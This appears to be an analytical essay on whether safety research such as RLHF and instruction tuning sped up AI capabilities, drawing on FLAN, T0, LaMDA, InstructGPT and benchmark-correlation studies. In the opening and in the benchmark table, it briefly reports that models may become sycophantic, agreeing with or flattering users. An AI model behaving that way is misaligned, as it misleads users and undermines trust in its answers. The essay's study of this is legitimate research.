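The GPT-4o update makes preference results harder to interpret. If labellers prefer 003's answers to 002's, or users return to a chatbot more often, RLHF may have made the model more helpful or only more agreeable, and OpenAI's own A/B tests couldn't distinguish the two. But the update doesn't show that the original ChatGPT owed its success to flattery. Millions of people came back to it, which is better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have restrained sycophancy.

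## Would these gains have come without safety researchers?

How much credit safety researchers deserve for a technique depends on what others would have built without them, and how soon. The best evidence is what others built at about the same time. In 2021, three teams in mainstream language research published methods for training models to follow instructions, and in January 2022 Google described a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its replies.

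### Instruction tuning had several inventors

In April 2021, Mishra and colleagues trained models on instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers (*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*). They believed they were the first to show that instructions help a model with new tasks.

Google's version followed in September. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, collected 62 public datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into 12 types and trained a separate copy for each test, leaving the type being tested out of the training data. The model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues did not present the work as safety research.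 They wanted models to perform better without examples because this would "expand their reach to a broader audience".

Their ablations showed that the instructions mattered, since copies trained on the same data without them did much worse. Instruction tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Bai and colleagues later saw a similar split between small and large models after RLHF, so the pattern isn't unique to safety techniques.

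BigScience, an open collaboration, introduced T0 a month after FLAN appeared and described FLAN as concurrent work. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote prompts for public datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets it hadn't trained on, at about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size.

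Three groups therefore reached much the same idea within about six months. OpenAI's safety researchers may have brought instruction tuning to customers sooner, but the technique clearly didn't depend on them.

### The nearest rivals to RLHF

RLHF had no rival as close as these. The closest in a large chatbot was probably the method Google used for LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and other workers marked whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Google trained the model to predict these ratings, along with separate ratings for safety. LaMDA generates several candidate replies, discards those with low predicted safety, and gives the user the remaining reply with the best predicted quality.

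LaMDA uses the predicted ratings to choose among replies, whereas RLHF uses them to change how the model writes. Google therefore had something much like a reward model, without the reinforcement learning. It also had an instruction-tuned model, FLAN, which was built from LaMDA's base model.

LaMDA is an ambiguous example of progress without safety research, however. Thoppilan and colleagues say their safety work can be understood as "a process for AI value alignment, at a high level". But they took their objectives from Google's AI Principles, which concern harm and unfair bias. A company can have commercial reasons to avoid both, so it might develop similar methods without worrying about catastrophe.

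Learning from preferences also had a history outside the safety field. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, cites a 2011 conference paper called "Preference-based policy learning". *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) cites a 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues among studies that compare possible actions in the same situation. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites APRIL, a 2018 system that combined preference learning with reinforcement learning to summarise text. APRIL came a year before OpenAI published its first RLHF work on language models.

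*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, also lists earlier uses of human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing. Researchers without a safety motive might well have combined these ideas with a large language model. But most of this work on text came after the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, so it may not be independent of safety research.

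### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the academic versions of instruction tuning. They trained one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data and another on about a million from T0's. From each training run, they kept the version that their own reward model scored highest, which should have helped the FLAN and T0 models. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points.

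Much of this lead didn't come from RLHF. Before applying RLHF, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers wrote to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labellers themselves. The table shows how often labellers preferred each model's answers to the imitation model's.

| Source of the training data | Imitation only | Imitation, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN's tasks | 30% | Not tested |
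| T0's tasks | 27% | Not tested |
| Prompts from customers and labellers | 50% (the baseline) | 73% |

The FLAN and T0 versions lost to the imitation model about as badly as the imitation model lost to InstructGPT, although Ouyang and colleagues call them "slightly worse" than the imitation model. Switching from academic data to OpenAI's own therefore helped about as much as adding RLHF. This split is approximate, since InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time, but would have done so 87% of the time if the labellers' choices had fitted the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

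The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between academic tasks and what customers ask for. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also thought the academic datasets lacked variety.

Under this explanation, much of the credit goes to OpenAI's access to customers. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3 and collected prompts from people who tried its models on a web page called the Playground. Any company with a similar service could have done the same. The safety motive may still have helped, because the alignment team's goal was to make models do what the user intends, which leads naturally to studying users' requests. But a product team would have had at least as much reason to study them.

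The test also favoured OpenAI, because the prompts came from the same kind of source as InstructGPT's training data. The result is good evidence that InstructGPT suited OpenAI's customers better than FLAN or T0 did, but it doesn't show that labellers would have preferred InstructGPT on the tasks the academic teams cared about.

### Would somebody else have built RLHF?

Christiano was confident that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He argued that safety researchers had worked on it before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have developed it once it did. If companies hadn't adopted it, he thought the most likely reason would have been that simpler methods worked just as well. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and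 had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

Habryka replied that the record didn't support this confidence. He said that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He also rejected Schulman as an example, because Schulman had safety motives and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him that it was speeding up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

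Researchers also move between labs, which makes independent examples hard to find. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, later left for DeepMind, so an RLHF team there would have been weak evidence that others could invent the method independently.

Habryka's observation shows that rivals weren't racing to build RLHF before ChatGPT. OpenAI had published the method for text in 2019 and improved it in 2020, so rivals could have copied it. But their inaction is weaker evidence about what they would have done later. ChatGPT showed how much money a good assistant could make, and even a ChatGPT without RLHF might have led competitors to look for ways to improve on it. If so, the delay would probably have been shorter than the years in which nobody was looking.

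Instruction tuning seems to have been easily replaceable, and RLHF less so. The older work on preferences and Google's use of predicted ratings make it hard to believe that RLHF would have gone undiscovered for long. But this evidence doesn't show when someone else would have discovered it, and neither do Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how far ChatGPT shortened timelines.

### What verifiable rewards owe to RLHF

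If RLHF made training with verifiable rewards possible, safety researchers may deserve some credit for recent gains in maths and code too. The two methods can use almost the same procedure, except that training with verifiable rewards replaces RLHF's reward model with a program that checks the answer.

OpenAI's RLHF researchers had to make this procedure work on language models. Christiano recalled that the project completed in 2019 required a lot of new infrastructure for training and scaling the models. Later teams could learn from the published results, and anyone with RLHF software could reuse much of it with a different source of reward.

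PPO, the underlying algorithm in InstructGPT, has a different origin. Schulman and colleagues published it in 2017 as a general method of reinforcement learning. Automatic scores are also a more traditional kind of reward than human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues used them as the standard for judging human feedback in 2017. Researchers could have thought of rewarding a language model for correct sums without knowing about RLHF.

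DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without preference data, but it did so years after others had applied reinforcement learning to language models, so R1-Zero may still have benefited from RLHF's tools and engineering experience. Any such benefit was probably mostly time saved, and I can't see a way to estimate it reliably.

### Sharing credit between techniques

Suppose a model scores 40 without techniques A and B, 55 with A alone, 50 with B alone, and 60 with both. A adds 15 points if developers apply it first (55 − 40), but only 10 if they apply it after B (60 − 50). Likewise, B adds 10 points if they apply it first and 5 if they apply it after A.

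The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a technique's gain over every possible order:

A's share = (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5

B's share = (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5

The shares add up to the full gain of 20 points, whereas counting each technique as if it came first would give 25 points of credit. The rule splits the five-point overlap equally.

Calculating Shapley values soon becomes expensive because each added technique doubles the number of model versions needed. Two techniques require four versions, but five require 32 and have 120 possible orders to average over. Even the comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 is incomplete, because OpenAI didn't publish a model that had RLHF on top of academic instruction data. We therefore can't calculate Shapley values for OpenAI's choice of data and its use of RLHF.

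An average over orders also doesn't measure how much would have been lost without safety researchers. Suppose A is RLHF and B is instruction tuning, which Google would have developed anyway. Without the safety researchers, the score would then be 50 instead of 60, so their contribution is 10 points, not 12.5. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a bonus between two teams, but to estimate what safety researchers added, we need to know which techniques would have existed without them.

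### Credit for arriving early

One critic of Christiano argued that safety researchers made no difference by developing RLHF if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano answered that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

Suppose a technique provides one unit of benefit a month, and without safety researchers it would have arrived six months later. Over five years it provides 60 units, but the researchers deserve credit for only the first six, or 10%. If the later version would have been only 80% as good, they also deserve credit for the difference over the remaining 54 months:

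credit = 6 × 1 + 54 × 0.2 = 16.8 units, or 28%

Benefits usually grow, and the reason for the growth can matter more than the length of the delay. Suppose the monthly benefit rises steadily over five years, from 1 unit in the first month to 60 in the last, for a total of 1,830. If it grows because demand for AI is rising anyway, a six-month delay loses only the first six months' benefit, 21 units, or about 1%. If growth begins only once the technique arrives, because people need time to adopt it, the delay makes all the later growth six months late, and the loss within the five years is 345 units, or 19%.

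This helps explain why people can agree about the likely delay and still disagree about its importance. Christiano thought the public would soon have noticed how good language models had become, so his view of ChatGPT is closer to the 1% case. Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which is closer to the 19% case. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.)

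### Why comparing different models doesn't settle it

Since few developers publish ablations, one could instead compare existing models to see whether the better-aligned ones are also more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for a different purpose, which was to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

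They first gave each model a capability score. They put its results on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K on a common scale, then found the weighted combination that varied most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

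| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a judge prefers | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −31.4% |
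| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every test, so a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse. GPQA is in the table because its creators intended it partly for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general ability.

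The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena don't show that preference training makes models more capable. Greater ability could make people like a model's answers more, or a company with more money could spend it on both a larger base model and better post-training. RLHF could also have a large effect without changing these correlations. If it added 10 points to every chat model's MT-Bench score, the models' ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation.

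Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores also correlated with capability among base models, at 64.2%, and that some of the best base models beat many chat models. This suggests that much of the relationship between MT-Bench scores and capability probably exists before alignment training. But it doesn't show how much alignment training would improve any given base model.

Their results for the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, show the same problem. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so ranking models by Brier score is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy. The score may still isolate calibration well when researchers use it to compare calibration methods on a single model.

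Correlations from a few models are also unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises safe behaviour with one that tests whether it refuses to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

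The choice of safety test matters as well. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported bias test, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A higher BBQ-accuracy score after safety training could therefore reflect better reasoning instead of less bias.

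### What an adequate experiment must hold fixed

A better experiment would start from a single base model and train one version with each combination of the techniques under study. It would use the same prompts for every version, unless the source of the prompts was also being tested. For InstructGPT, that would mean adding the missing model, trained with both academic data and RLHF.

Human effort has to be equal too. If labellers spend 1,000 hours comparing answers for the RLHF version, labellers for the imitation version should spend as long writing or selecting good answers. OpenAI's summarisation team couldn't afford this comparison in 2020. Where a model supplies the feedback, the imitation version should be able to learn from that model's answers. Otherwise the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of distillation.

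Each version should also get the same training compute and the same number of attempts at each question. The researchers should test them with and without solved examples, and with one attempt and many, to see how much of any gain comes from elicitation. For open-ended answers, they should use judges who had no part in the training and correct for answer length. To isolate the effect of safety data, they should compare a model trained for helpfulness alone with one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness.

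They would need to repeat all of this with several random seeds, because many of the published gains are small enough to be due to chance. They would also need models of several sizes from one family. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), most studies of how safety changes with size use only two to five sizes or mix different families, and they define safety in different ways. Mixing families makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of each developer's data and methods.

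To estimate how much longer these gains would have taken without safety researchers, we would need historical evidence, such as dated internal plans from Google and other companies showing when they began to consider RLHF, what prompted them, and whether they had a workable alternative. We can't measure this delay with a training run, because no run can reproduce how companies would have acted if safety researchers had worked on something else.
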